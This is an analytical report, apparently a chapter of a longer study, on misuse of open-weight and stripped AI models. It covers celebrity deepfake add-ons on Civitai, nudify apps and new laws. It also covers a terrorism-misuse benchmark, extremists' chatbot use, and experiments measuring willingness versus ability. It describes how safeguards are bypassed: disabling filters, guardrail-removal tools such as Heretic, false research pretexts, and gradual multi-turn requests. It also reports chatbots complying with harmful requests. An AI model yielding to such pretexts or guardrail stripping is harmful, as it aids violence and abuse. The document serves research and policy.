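An image model turns a written description into a picture. It learns from a huge collection of images, but it can't produce a good likeness of someone who rarely appears in them. A user can get around this with an add-on, a small file trained on photographs of one person that lets the model produce that person's likeness. Training the add-on leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so it needs far less computing power than retraining the whole model. Illustrators can use the same method to keep a character's face consistent.

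Filters do little to prevent misuse of open-weight image models, such as Stable Diffusion (released in 2022), just as they do little for open-weight language models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that people who run a model on their own computers can turn its filter off.

Unlike abliteration, an add-on gives the model an ability it lacked, and the filter was so easy to avoid that removing it took almost no work. But both kinds of modification became easy enough that people could do them without understanding how the models work.

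### The Oxford count

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute measured how common these add-ons had become. They collected data up to December 2024 from Civitai, a site for sharing image models, where uploaders could tag a model "Celebrity". Models with this tag were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. They counted 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022.

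The commonly quoted figures of 35,000 models and 15 million downloads are therefore accurate, but they don't refer only to sexual material. SWGfL's *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*, a post by a British online-safety charity, describes them as models for creating synthetic sexual content, which goes further than the study does. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". These shares probably understate how often people used the models for sexual images, since Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't test what the models produced.

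The share depicting women comes from a different part of the study, in which researchers hand-labelled 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face with Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer image model, in their names. About 2,080 targeted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names. (The paper's total is 2,083, two more than the sum of its subtotals, but this doesn't affect the percentage.) Similarly, of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

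According to the study, adapting a model takes 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. These figures are less reliable than the study's counts because the researchers took them from uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials. Some of the most popular models used around 200 photographs, and the 15 minutes comes from a video advertising how quick the process is. The card is also at the top of the gaming range, though Hawkins and colleagues write as if an ordinary laptop would be enough. But even if the work takes ten times as long as advertised, a beginner with the right computer could finish it in an afternoon.

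The release of Flux, a better base model, in August 2024 seems to have increased the supply. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people. The researchers think cheap adaptation was the main reason for the overall growth, which is plausible, though Civitai itself was also growing.

All of these models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of the accounts had shared one model each, and one had shared 975. Uploaders received about $1,500 in tips in total, or roughly four cents per model, so money can't have been much of a motive. As with language models stripped of their guardrails, a small group of hobbyists supplied a much larger number of downloaders.

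### From add-on files to nudify apps

One skilled person can remove a language model's guardrails for everybody, but each image-model add-on depicts only one person. People who only downloaded add-ons could target only those someone else had already chosen, mostly actors, musicians and internet personalities. At least one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, but the typical schoolgirl or office worker would not have been among them. Somebody who wanted to target a classmate would have had to collect photographs and make the add-on himself.

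Nudify apps take even less skill to use than the add-ons. The user uploads a photograph, and the app produces a fake nude image of the person in it. He doesn't need an add-on, a graphics card or any knowledge of AI. The first such apps appeared in 2019, before Stable Diffusion, so they didn't develop out of the add-ons. They resemble booters, since an operator does the technical work and the customer only picks a target.

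App stores are often the main way people find these apps, and search engines are another, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. A boy can therefore come across one on his phone without visiting a specialist site.

Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had encountered one. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because many students can hear about the same image.

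Reports from victims are better evidence. In Britain, children can ask a service called Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports about images that the children believed someone had faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these images may have come from ordinary photo editing. Greater awareness of the service could also explain part of the rise. Still, the rate has roughly doubled in a year, and many children probably never report the images.

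The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. It assessed 6,310 AI-made still images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

The longer trend is less regular. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-made images and videos for 2025, up 14% from the year before, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). If the IWF counted both years the same way, still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The totals also depend on where IWF analysts looked, and finding one large collection could change them a lot.

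Better tools are the most likely explanation for the 260-fold increase in videos in a year. The number of people who want such material can't have grown that much, but AI video improved enormously over the same period.

None of these figures show which tools people used, so the share of the harm that came from modified open-weight models is unknown. Some of it came from closed services such as X's chatbot Grok, which drew heavy criticism for altering photographs of real people, including children. A closed model with weak safeguards can evidently cause the same sort of harm as an open one, at least until its owner tightens them.

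### Bans by hosting sites and pressure on payments

On 27 May 2025, less than three weeks after the Oxford study appeared online, the Oxford Internet Institute welcomed Civitai's promise to remove every model that depicted an identifiable person. The institute added a note to its *dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) saying that all 35,000 models in the study would disappear once Civitai did this. As with stripped language models, removal doesn't affect copies people have already saved.

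Payment companies had also been putting pressure on Civitai, which had large computing bills and needed to take cards. They could hardly have influenced the uploaders, who earned almost nothing. As with booters, such pressure only works on people who have something to sell. Commercial deepfake sites also need to take cards. A 2023 NBC News investigation, which Hawkins and colleagues cite, was headlined "Found through Google, bought with Visa and Mastercard".

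Some evidence suggests that a site can keep models out by enforcing its rules strictly. Civitai had long enforced its ban on realistic depictions of minors much more strictly than its rules on depictions of adults. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing another five to ten models a month, and the Oxford researchers found no model on the site designed for realistic pictures of minors. But they also note that people usually share such material in more restricted places, so finding none on a public site may be little guide to the total supply.

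The evidence from Hugging Face is weaker. The site's rules explicitly prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it, and it hosted 197 of the hand-labelled deepfake models, compared with 1,884 on Civitai. But this comparison makes Hugging Face look better than it should, because on Civitai the researchers looked only at add-ons, the type people mostly use for deepfakes. The two sites also attract different users.

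### Laws on images, models and apps

The American Take It Down Act makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $53,088 per violation.

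The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, wrote to 15 large companies shortly before the deadline, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). The day after the deadline, Newsroom America reported warning letters to a dozen websites. The law covers sites that mainly carry users' own content and sites that routinely publish such images. It excludes email and broadband providers (Mondaq, *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, 2026). A victim also has to find out that an image exists before she can ask anyone to remove it, and by then her classmates may have seen it.

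Britain's Online Safety Act prohibits sharing sexual deepfakes, and in 2025 the government said it intended to make creating them a crime as well. It is also now an offence to adapt an AI model to produce child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries up to five years in prison. Police can therefore in principle act against someone who modified a model for this purpose without tracing each image it produced.

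Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned marketing, putting into service or using AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services.

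The ban also covers apps that don't advertise themselves as nudifiers. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), a provider can't put an AI system on the market without adequate technical safeguards against producing such material. This is a reasonable demand of a company that runs a closed image generator, but it is less clear what would count as adequate for an open-weight model, where the user can switch off a filter. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 2027.

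Many national authorities may lack the legal powers to enforce the EU's ban on nudify apps, according to a Tech Policy Press warning cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). The article also quotes the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz, who objects that victims have to show they are identifiable in the image, which makes protection harder to get.

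Laws against tools can also be too broad. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026), writing on the blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for Musk or for nudify apps but considers the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. Software for editing photographs of people has many ordinary uses, and a ban on every tool capable of producing a fake nude would cover a lot of it.

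There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has reduced the number of sexual deepfakes. The EU ban is too recent to judge, and the American removal duty had been in force for only six weeks when the latest British figures ended. The British figures are also a poor test of Civitai's promise. They kept rising after it, but they mostly concern children, whom Civitai's rules already protected. Researchers could measure visits to nudify apps before and after app stores remove them, as others have measured attacks before and after police closed booters.

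### Why the harm followed so directly

A sexual deepfake is harmful as soon as it exists or, on a narrower view, as soon as someone shares it. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026) quotes an IWF analyst who says that victims feel its creation and distribution as keenly as with traditional forms of abuse. Sharing an image takes a few seconds and no skill. By contrast, most dangerous answers from a language model are harmful only if someone acts on them successfully. Malware has to run on somebody else's computer, and instructions for a weapon have to work despite problems with materials and equipment and the user's own mistakes.

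Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a sexual image of someone they know and get it, which produces 1,000 deepfakes. Another 1,000 ask for malware, and 300 get code that works, 50 get it onto a victim's computer and 10 make any money. If an easier tool doubles the number of people who get an answer, it adds 1,000 deepfakes but at most about 10 profitable crimes, and probably fewer, because the people it brings in are likely to be worse than average at the remaining steps.

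Users of an image model can also see immediately whether a picture is good enough, and if it isn't, they lose only a few minutes and can try again. A mistake in a technical answer may go unnoticed until the end and ruin the whole plan.

Nothing like a software patch can prevent sexual deepfakes, because nobody can make a person's face impossible to imitate. Platforms can usefully limit how far an image spreads, but some of the harm has already happened by then.

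A further reason is that most people couldn't have made these images before. Photo-editing software could produce fakes long before AI, but making a convincing one took skill and patience, so the adapted image models greatly increased what most people could do.

### Stripped language models that work the same way

Few uses of stripped language models produce output that is harmful in itself and that the user couldn't have produced otherwise. A threat or abusive message does harm as soon as the victim reads it, but anyone can write one. A stripped model mainly helps by writing hundreds of different messages, or by writing them in a language the user doesn't speak. That could matter a great deal to the target of an organised harassment campaign, but much less in a dispute between two neighbours.

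Sexual text about real people, including the role-play that sexualises children, is closer to the image case because it needs no further work and an unmodified model would normally refuse to write it. Text about a real person is less likely than a realistic picture to be mistaken for evidence of a real event, so it probably damages their reputation less, but it can still humiliate them.

The closest parallel to sexual deepfakes among text models may be a model that encourages its user to commit suicide or attack someone. The text does harm when someone reads it, and a lonely person can't easily find an enthusiastic companion without the model. The victim may be the user, who didn't necessarily intend any harm. He is also unlikely to remove a model's guardrails himself, so the greater danger is probably a companion app that someone else built on a model without them.

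Scam letters fall somewhere in between. The letter itself is finished, but the fraudster still has to find people to send it to, keep up the deception when they reply and collect the money without getting caught. Propaganda still needs an audience. Help with hacking or weapons usually leaves the user with the most to do, so removing the guardrails is a smaller part of the task.

These categories depend on what models can do, though. If an open-weight model only writes attack code, its user has to do the rest, but if it can also carry out the attack, he has little more to do than choose a victim, like the user of a nudify app. GLM-5.2's partial success in AISI's simulated network attack suggests that open-weight models can already do some of the work that used to require a skilled person.

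## The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark and recorded use by extremists

A terrorist who gets an answer from a language model still has to carry out the attack, so a stripped model's contribution is harder to judge than an image model's contribution to a deepfake. The main attempt to measure it is a pilot test published in July 2026 by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. Two stripped models complied with almost every request, but ordinary models also complied fairly often, especially when the user lied about their reasons. In the best-documented cases of extremists using AI, they relied on ordinary chatbots.

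### How the pilot worked

Tech Against Terrorism listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them on 27 models. Four models were closed and 23 were open-weight, and they ranged from 7 billion parameters to large flagships. The testers wrote three versions of each request, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no particular purpose or claimed to be a researcher. Every request was in English, and each model had one chance to answer it. This produced nearly 2,500 answers, or about 90 per model.

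Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the pilot, reports that the models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all answers gave what the organisation calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds. In the remaining 10% or so, the model didn't fully refuse but gave nothing usable by the organisation's own standard.

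The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring guns. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection and about using AI agents to plan or act. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, criticizes AI labs for concentrating on catastrophic weapons, hacking and rogue AI and paying too little attention to terrorism. That focus could explain the pattern, since a lab worried about mass casualties would train its model on questions about bombs long before questions about knives.

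### What stripping added

The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Third parties had made both from open-weight models, and anyone could download them from a mainstream site. Tech Against Terrorism also tested the unmodified versions, but the press release doesn't give their scores, so these figures don't show how much removing the guardrails changed the models' behavior.

Anyone who assumes that an ordinary model refuses everything will credit stripping with the whole 89 or 100 points. In the pilot, however, average compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when he claimed to be doing research, although the technical content of the request was the same. (DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes the 42% as a rise from 32%, but the 32% is the share of usable answers across all three wordings.)

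If those averages cover all 27 models, the two stripped ones raise them slightly. Excluding those two, and assuming that the stated purpose hardly affects a stripped model's compliance, the others complied with about 11% of openly harmful requests and 38% of requests presented as research. Switching to a stripped model would then raise the compliance rate by about 84 percentage points for a user who admits he is planning an attack, and by about 57 for one who falsely claims to be doing research. Making that false claim to one of the other models would achieve about a third of the 84-point increase, with no software, hardware or skill.

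The gap is still large, so guardrails still matter and removal tools can still do harm. Its size also depends on the subject. Removing guardrails could make a big difference to someone asking about explosives, because ordinary models refuse most of those requests. For someone asking how to avoid detection, it can unlock at most about a third of requests, because ordinary models already comply with the rest.

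A user could also choose one of the two models from the French company Mistral, which ranked lowest in the pilot along with the stripped pair. Some hosted chatbots have done badly on other tests too. In one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN, Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses and Perplexity in 100%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Some of that test's questions were milder, such as requests for campus maps or advice on rifles, so the percentages aren't comparable with the pilot's. They may also be out of date, since Meta and Microsoft claimed to have made fixes and Google and OpenAI said they had newer models in place (Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*).

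The AI security company Alice did compare six models before and after removing their guardrails with Heretic. Its co-founder describes the test in Orr (2026), *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*. Alice gave each version 110 requests about weapons, malware, phishing, child exploitation and violent extremism. The original models consistently refused, while the stripped versions answered 96–100% of the requests. Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing every request to answering every one, so strong safety training apparently gave it no protection against Heretic.

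This is good evidence that Heretic works, but it probably overstates how much the tool helps a cunning user. Several of the requests that Orr quotes state a criminal purpose, and guardrails work best against people who do that. Alice could easily have repeated the test with false reasons for the requests. Alice also reported only whether the models complied, not whether their answers were right.

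### Going beyond public information

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on.

The testers had an automated agent run web searches equivalent to each request to establish what was publicly available. It collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and the testers graded the difference between that and the model's answer. This design is sensible because it addresses the common objection that everything is on the internet anyway. But the result depends on how well the agent searched. If it missed things that a patient person could find, the testers would wrongly credit the model for providing them. The time limit also affects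 the result. Hadley conceded to DW that "a determined person will eventually find most information", and said that models mainly change how quickly and easily people get it.

The grading is also hard to assess. Tech Against Terrorism graded the answers itself, and didn't report in its press release whether the graders were weapons experts, other staff or a language model, or how often they agreed. A count of models with "at least one" such answer is very sensitive to grading mistakes. Suppose each model answered 30 questions about these weapons, and the graders wrongly passed 3% of the answers that contained nothing new. About 60% of the models, or 16 of the 27, would then have at least one false success. The true error rate may be much lower, but until someone measures it, the count of 15 is weak evidence. Testing whether such answers would work in practice would take a different kind of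 experiment.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is weak evidence about removal tools. Only two of the 15 models in the pilot had their guardrails removed. The pilot also compared the models with a search engine, which is the wrong baseline for judging Heretic.

### What one question can't test

Hadley regards the pilot's figures as a lower bound because real users can ask again, and Alice's tests of leading closed models in February 2026 support him. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, describes testers who used ordinary conversation and no technical tricks. In one 54-page session, the model gave detailed help with dangerous biological materials, from acquiring them to using them. Each request seemed a reasonable next step after the last, so the model never refused. Specialists in chemistry and biology checked the answers, whereas the pilot's press release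 doesn't mention such a check. But Klempner gives striking examples and no failure rate, so it's unclear how often this happens.

A long conversation can also reveal a user's intent. Gizmodo quotes a chatbot that listed a user's earlier questions, about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and a particular school's map, and refused to help him find a knife shop. On its own, the question about knife shops would have looked innocent. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a test that simulates whole conversations about violent extremism (Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*), which should help show which effect is stronger.

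If persistence usually weakens guardrails, a patient user will get more than the pilot's 42% from an ordinary model. Removing the guardrails would then add less than the pilot suggests, though it would still save him the 54 pages.

### What extremists are known to have used

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of incidents, covering mass violence as well as terrorism. It lists more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. A link to a death doesn't mean that the attacker needed AI to kill. The organisation gives no figure for how many cases involved a model with its guardrails removed.

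The best-known cases involve ordinary chatbots. DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a Finnish school in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. The Canadian province of British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who carried out a mass shooting there in February 2026.

Such cases are easier to discover than ones involving stripped models. A company that runs a chatbot may have records of what a suspect asked, but a model run on his own computer leaves traces only there, where investigators have to find them. So a shortage of known cases is weaker evidence that extremists rarely use stripped models than it would be for ChatGPT.

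Interviews partly solve this problem because former fighters can describe tools that left no records. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described both of the group's main factions using AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past operations. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one of them told her (Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026)).

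The tools they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. These are mainstream products with guardrails, which the fighters seem to have got past fairly well. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* says they disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects, much as the pilot's testers did when they claimed to be researchers. ISIS has reportedly offered training in getting past AI safety filters since 2023, and it trained Boko Haram commanders, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

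Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and 27 people can't represent every terrorist group. Juelich wrote only that users had "circumvented some safeguards" (ADF Magazine), so the chatbots presumably still refused some requests. But the interviews fit what researchers have seen online. According to DW, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who study extremism, described supporters of groups such as ISIS trading prompts, discussing how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These people would have little reason to pay for ChatGPT if they thought a free stripped model would serve them as well.

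The evidence that extremists use stripped models is anecdotal. WXXI News relays a report from the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, about someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and the person may have been boasting. "Uncensored" could also mean either a stripped model or a permissive chatbot. The recommendation of Heretic on a cybercrime forum is a little more informative because it shows that people on such forums know about the tool, but it concerned scam calls. The listings that Lin and colleagues found on underground forums weren't mainly about terrorism either.

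In 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, considered the threat from generative AI "purely theoretical" without further evidence of use (Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*). That description no longer fits ordinary chatbots, but it is still close to accurate for models whose guardrails have been removed.

### Efficiency or transformation

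Using AI for an attack doesn't necessarily make it worse. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that generative AI lets terrorists do familiar things faster and more cheaply, but that there is little evidence that it gives them new capabilities. For example, it can produce more propaganda, but everyone else can produce more content too, and people have only so much attention. It can speed up research on a target, but terrorists could already do much of that from a laptop.

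They are even more sceptical about new kinds of weapon. Terrorists usually innovate with ordinary things, as when the Provisional IRA turned a cheap Swiss parking timer into a bomb component. Chemical and biological weapons require practical skill as well as information. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in them from the 1990s but has yet to show a serious operational capability.

Glazzard and colleagues also point to earlier false alarms. Western leaders spent years warning about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and then about devastating cyberattacks. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists used knives and vehicles instead, and devoting money and attention to imagined threats leaves less for dealing with real attacks like these.

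The article cites the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadis don't seem to be using generative AI, because they don't need it. Juelich's interviews are evidence against this, since Boko Haram evidently found a need. Her findings are easier to reconcile with the main argument, because the group already planned raids and made bombs before it used AI. Hadley himself took nearly the same view in July 2025, when he told The Guardian that terrorists were using AI to "accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities" (ADF Magazine (2026)).

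A weakness in the argument is that efficiency can increase the number of attacks. Klempner claims that each time the effort needed for a plot doubles, about half of the would-be attackers give up. By that rule, if 10 people would have carried through a plot without help, a tool that halved the effort would raise the number to 20, even though none of them could do anything that terrorists hadn't done before.

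The rule may be too simple, and a model saves effort on only part of a plot. If research makes up a quarter of the work and AI halves it, the total effort falls by an eighth and the number of people who persist rises from 10 to about 11. Those people still have to get materials, avoid the police and be willing to kill. This smaller effect is closer to the view of Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, who told DW that he expects many more attacks to involve AI but doesn't think it will make them more successful or cause a lot more of them.

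Klempner also applies the rule to open-weight models. He argues that switching to one and learning to remove its guardrails would double the effort of a plot and so deter about half of the people who might try. That is hard to believe now that people can use Heretic or download a copy with the guardrails already removed.

### Cheap, simple and unobserved

Hadley agrees with nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning but thinks it makes stripped models more worrying. He argues that if terrorists prefer mundane tools, they should like these models. Glazzard and colleagues used two lists of qualities that attract terrorists to a technology, including being cheap, easy to obtain, simple to use, reliable and hard to detect. Hadley replies that a stripped frontier model on private hardware meets these criteria almost perfectly. It needs no account, keeps no logs for a company to inspect and has no provider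 who can cut the user off.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks stripped models are exotic. Glazzard and colleagues discuss ways around guardrails, such as clever prompts and fine-tuning, but not the thousands of stripped models that people can download. However, they acknowledge that nobody has validated their two lists of criteria, so the lists are weak support for either side, and a high score on them is weak evidence that terrorists will adopt something.

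Hadley's ideal tool also combines low cost, privacy and high capability, which no single model does at present. A small stripped model is cheap and private, but less capable than the best models. Kimi K3 is far more capable but too large to run at home. Hadley acknowledges this, but calls it a problem of logistics that disappears once someone offers a stripped version as a hosted service. He is right, and Abliteration AI already does this cheaply with GLM-5.3, but its customers give up the privacy of a home computer.

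Stripped models may also be unreliable. Hadley counts reliability among their attractions, but he also notes that removing guardrails can measurably damage performance. A few mistakes that a novelist could tolerate may kill someone working with explosives, as the former Boko Haram fighter's remark about trial and error suggests.

Privacy is the most persuasive part of Hadley's case, but it comes from running the model on one's own computer, whether or not anyone has removed its guardrails. An extremist who downloads an ordinary open-weight model and pretends to be a researcher is just as hard to observe. Removing the guardrails also gets him the answers that the model would refuse to give a supposed researcher. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than Hadley's comparison with a commercial chatbot implies.

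Hadley worries most about lonely and often very young people who radicalise themselves. He argues that the danger to them builds gradually over a long exchange, in which a model can settle a doubt, correct a mistake and treat the plan as worthwhile, rather than coming from one decisive piece of information. He told DW that finding a bomb-making manual is very different from having a coach. Klein also thinks that AI can speed up someone's move towards violence by validating grievances, though she added that there isn't necessarily evidence of it creating more terrorists. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that a chatbot can automate radicalisation, which they see as a messy process that depends heavily on other people.

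Hadley's benchmark can't settle this disagreement because it allows only one answer and so can't measure the effect of months of encouragement. Researchers would have to compare long conversations with stripped and ordinary models, and even then they could hardly test the effect on vulnerable teenagers. The danger is plausible, and stripping probably makes it worse, since a model that never refuses won't break off the conversation.

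Extremists could also come to value stripped models more than they do now. Many extremists have little need to switch, because ordinary chatbots often comply when users give a false reason for a request. If companies fix that weakness, or if more suspects go to prison because of their chat records, a free model on a home computer will look more attractive. Better safeguards on closed models would still be worth having, because some people wouldn't bother to switch and the rest would usually end up with a weaker model.

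## Experiments that separate a model's willingness from its ability

A stripped model that complies with nearly every request, like the two in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, may still be of little use to a criminal. Some of its answers will be wrong, and he may be unable to act on the right ones. The simplest way to combine these obstacles is to multiply three chances:

chance of success = willingness × ability × follow-through

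Willingness is the chance that the model complies with a request. Ability is the chance that a compliant answer works, and follow-through is the chance that the user manages to act on a working answer. Removal tools directly change only willingness.

Suppose a model complies with 20% of some kind of harmful request, half of its answers work, and the user can act on one working answer in ten. The user then succeeds 1% of the time. If removing the guardrails raises compliance to 100%, the user succeeds 5% of the time. With a weaker model that has the same guardrails but only 5% of whose answers work, removing them raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Reporting only the fivefold increase would make the two models look equally worrying, even though the success rate rises by four percentage points with the stronger model and only 0.4 points with the weaker one.

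The formula doesn't account for repeated attempts, which help a user more against refusals than against wrong answers, because he can see a refusal but may not notice an error. It also leaves out the slight damage that removing the guardrails can do to a model's ability. And it gives the user's chance of success with the model, so his uplift is smaller than that if he could have succeeded some other way.

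### One flaw, three sizes of model

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, measured willingness and ability separately. They asked three coding models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to add a well-known flaw called SQL injection to safe programs. The flaw lets an attacker slip commands into a database through a login form, for example. The researchers wanted flawed code to train software that detects such flaws.

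The researchers used 70 programs: 20 longer web applications and 50 short snippets. Each model received every program three times before stripping and three times after. Automated scanners then checked for the flaw, and two of the researchers inspected everything a scanner flagged.

| Model size (parameters) | Programs | Refused before stripping | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
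| 3 billion | Longer | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion | Short | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion | Longer | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion | Short | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion | Short | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Stripping the guardrails cut refusals to zero or nearly zero everywhere. The largest model went from complete failure to success in 88–97% of cases. The smallest gained nothing because it had hardly refused before, and it still failed more than half the time. In some failures it copied the safe program and only added a comment, and in others it changed the wrong part.

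With its guardrails in place, the 14-billion-parameter model had the lowest success rate of the three. A developer who tested only the original versions would have concluded that the most capable model was the least able to do the task.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model allow a rough check of the formula. On the longer programs, the original complied with 16 of 60 requests and succeeded in 13 of those, or 81%. If stripping changes only willingness, the stripped version should succeed at about the same rate. It succeeded 90% of the time, but the original's rate is based on only 16 answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

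Stripping may have slightly reduced the models' ability, though. In all three rows of the table where the original rarely refused, success fell by between two and seven points afterwards. Carleo and colleagues treat the falls for the smallest model as roughly within normal variation between runs. That is fair, but it is slightly suspicious that all three changes went the same way.

The experiment covers one flaw, one programming language and one family of models. SQL injection is among the first flaws that security courses teach, so a model that inserts it 90% of the time might do much worse at writing malware. Putting a flaw into a program on one's own computer harms nobody, so the experiment doesn't measure follow-through.

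The researchers ran all of the models, including the 14-billion-parameter one with its guardrails removed, in compressed form on a laptop with no separate graphics card, which shows that the task needs little hardware.

### Why stripping gains value as models improve

If stripping removes all refusals and does no damage, the formula gives its benefit to a misuser as

gain = (1 − original willingness) × ability × follow-through

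The gain from removing guardrails is large only if the original model refuses often and is able to do the task. The 14-billion-parameter model met both conditions, while the smallest model met neither. Some other coding models that Carleo and colleagues tried in a pilot didn't refuse the requests, so there was no reason to modify them.

If developers of open-weight models keep guardrails equally strong as the models improve, the gain from removing the guardrails grows in proportion to the models' ability, even if nobody improves the removal tools. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) multiplied models' compliance by their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge. In two model families, the gap in this measure between original and stripped versions widened with model size. A new removal tool is therefore most useful for tasks that only the newest models can do,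 where older stripped copies can't be used instead.

The formula also gives a larger gain from stripping when a developer improves a model's guardrails. Suppose a model could do some harmful task 80% of the time, and its developer raises the refusal rate from 50% to 90%. The gain from stripping, before allowing for follow-through, rises from 40 points to 72, although the stripped copy is as dangerous as before. A large gap between the original and stripped versions can therefore be a sign of good guardrails. The stripped version's abilities matter more than the size of the gap when deciding whether to release the model's weights.

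### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing, and then to be as good as possible at hacking and at biology relevant to weapons (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker can raise a model's ability as well as its willingness, whereas somebody running Heretic raises only its willingness.

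In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it always refused, and the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. Training the model to use a web browser also helped. But the retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

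The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that didn't refuse requests. Gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. The two models scored about the same on separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

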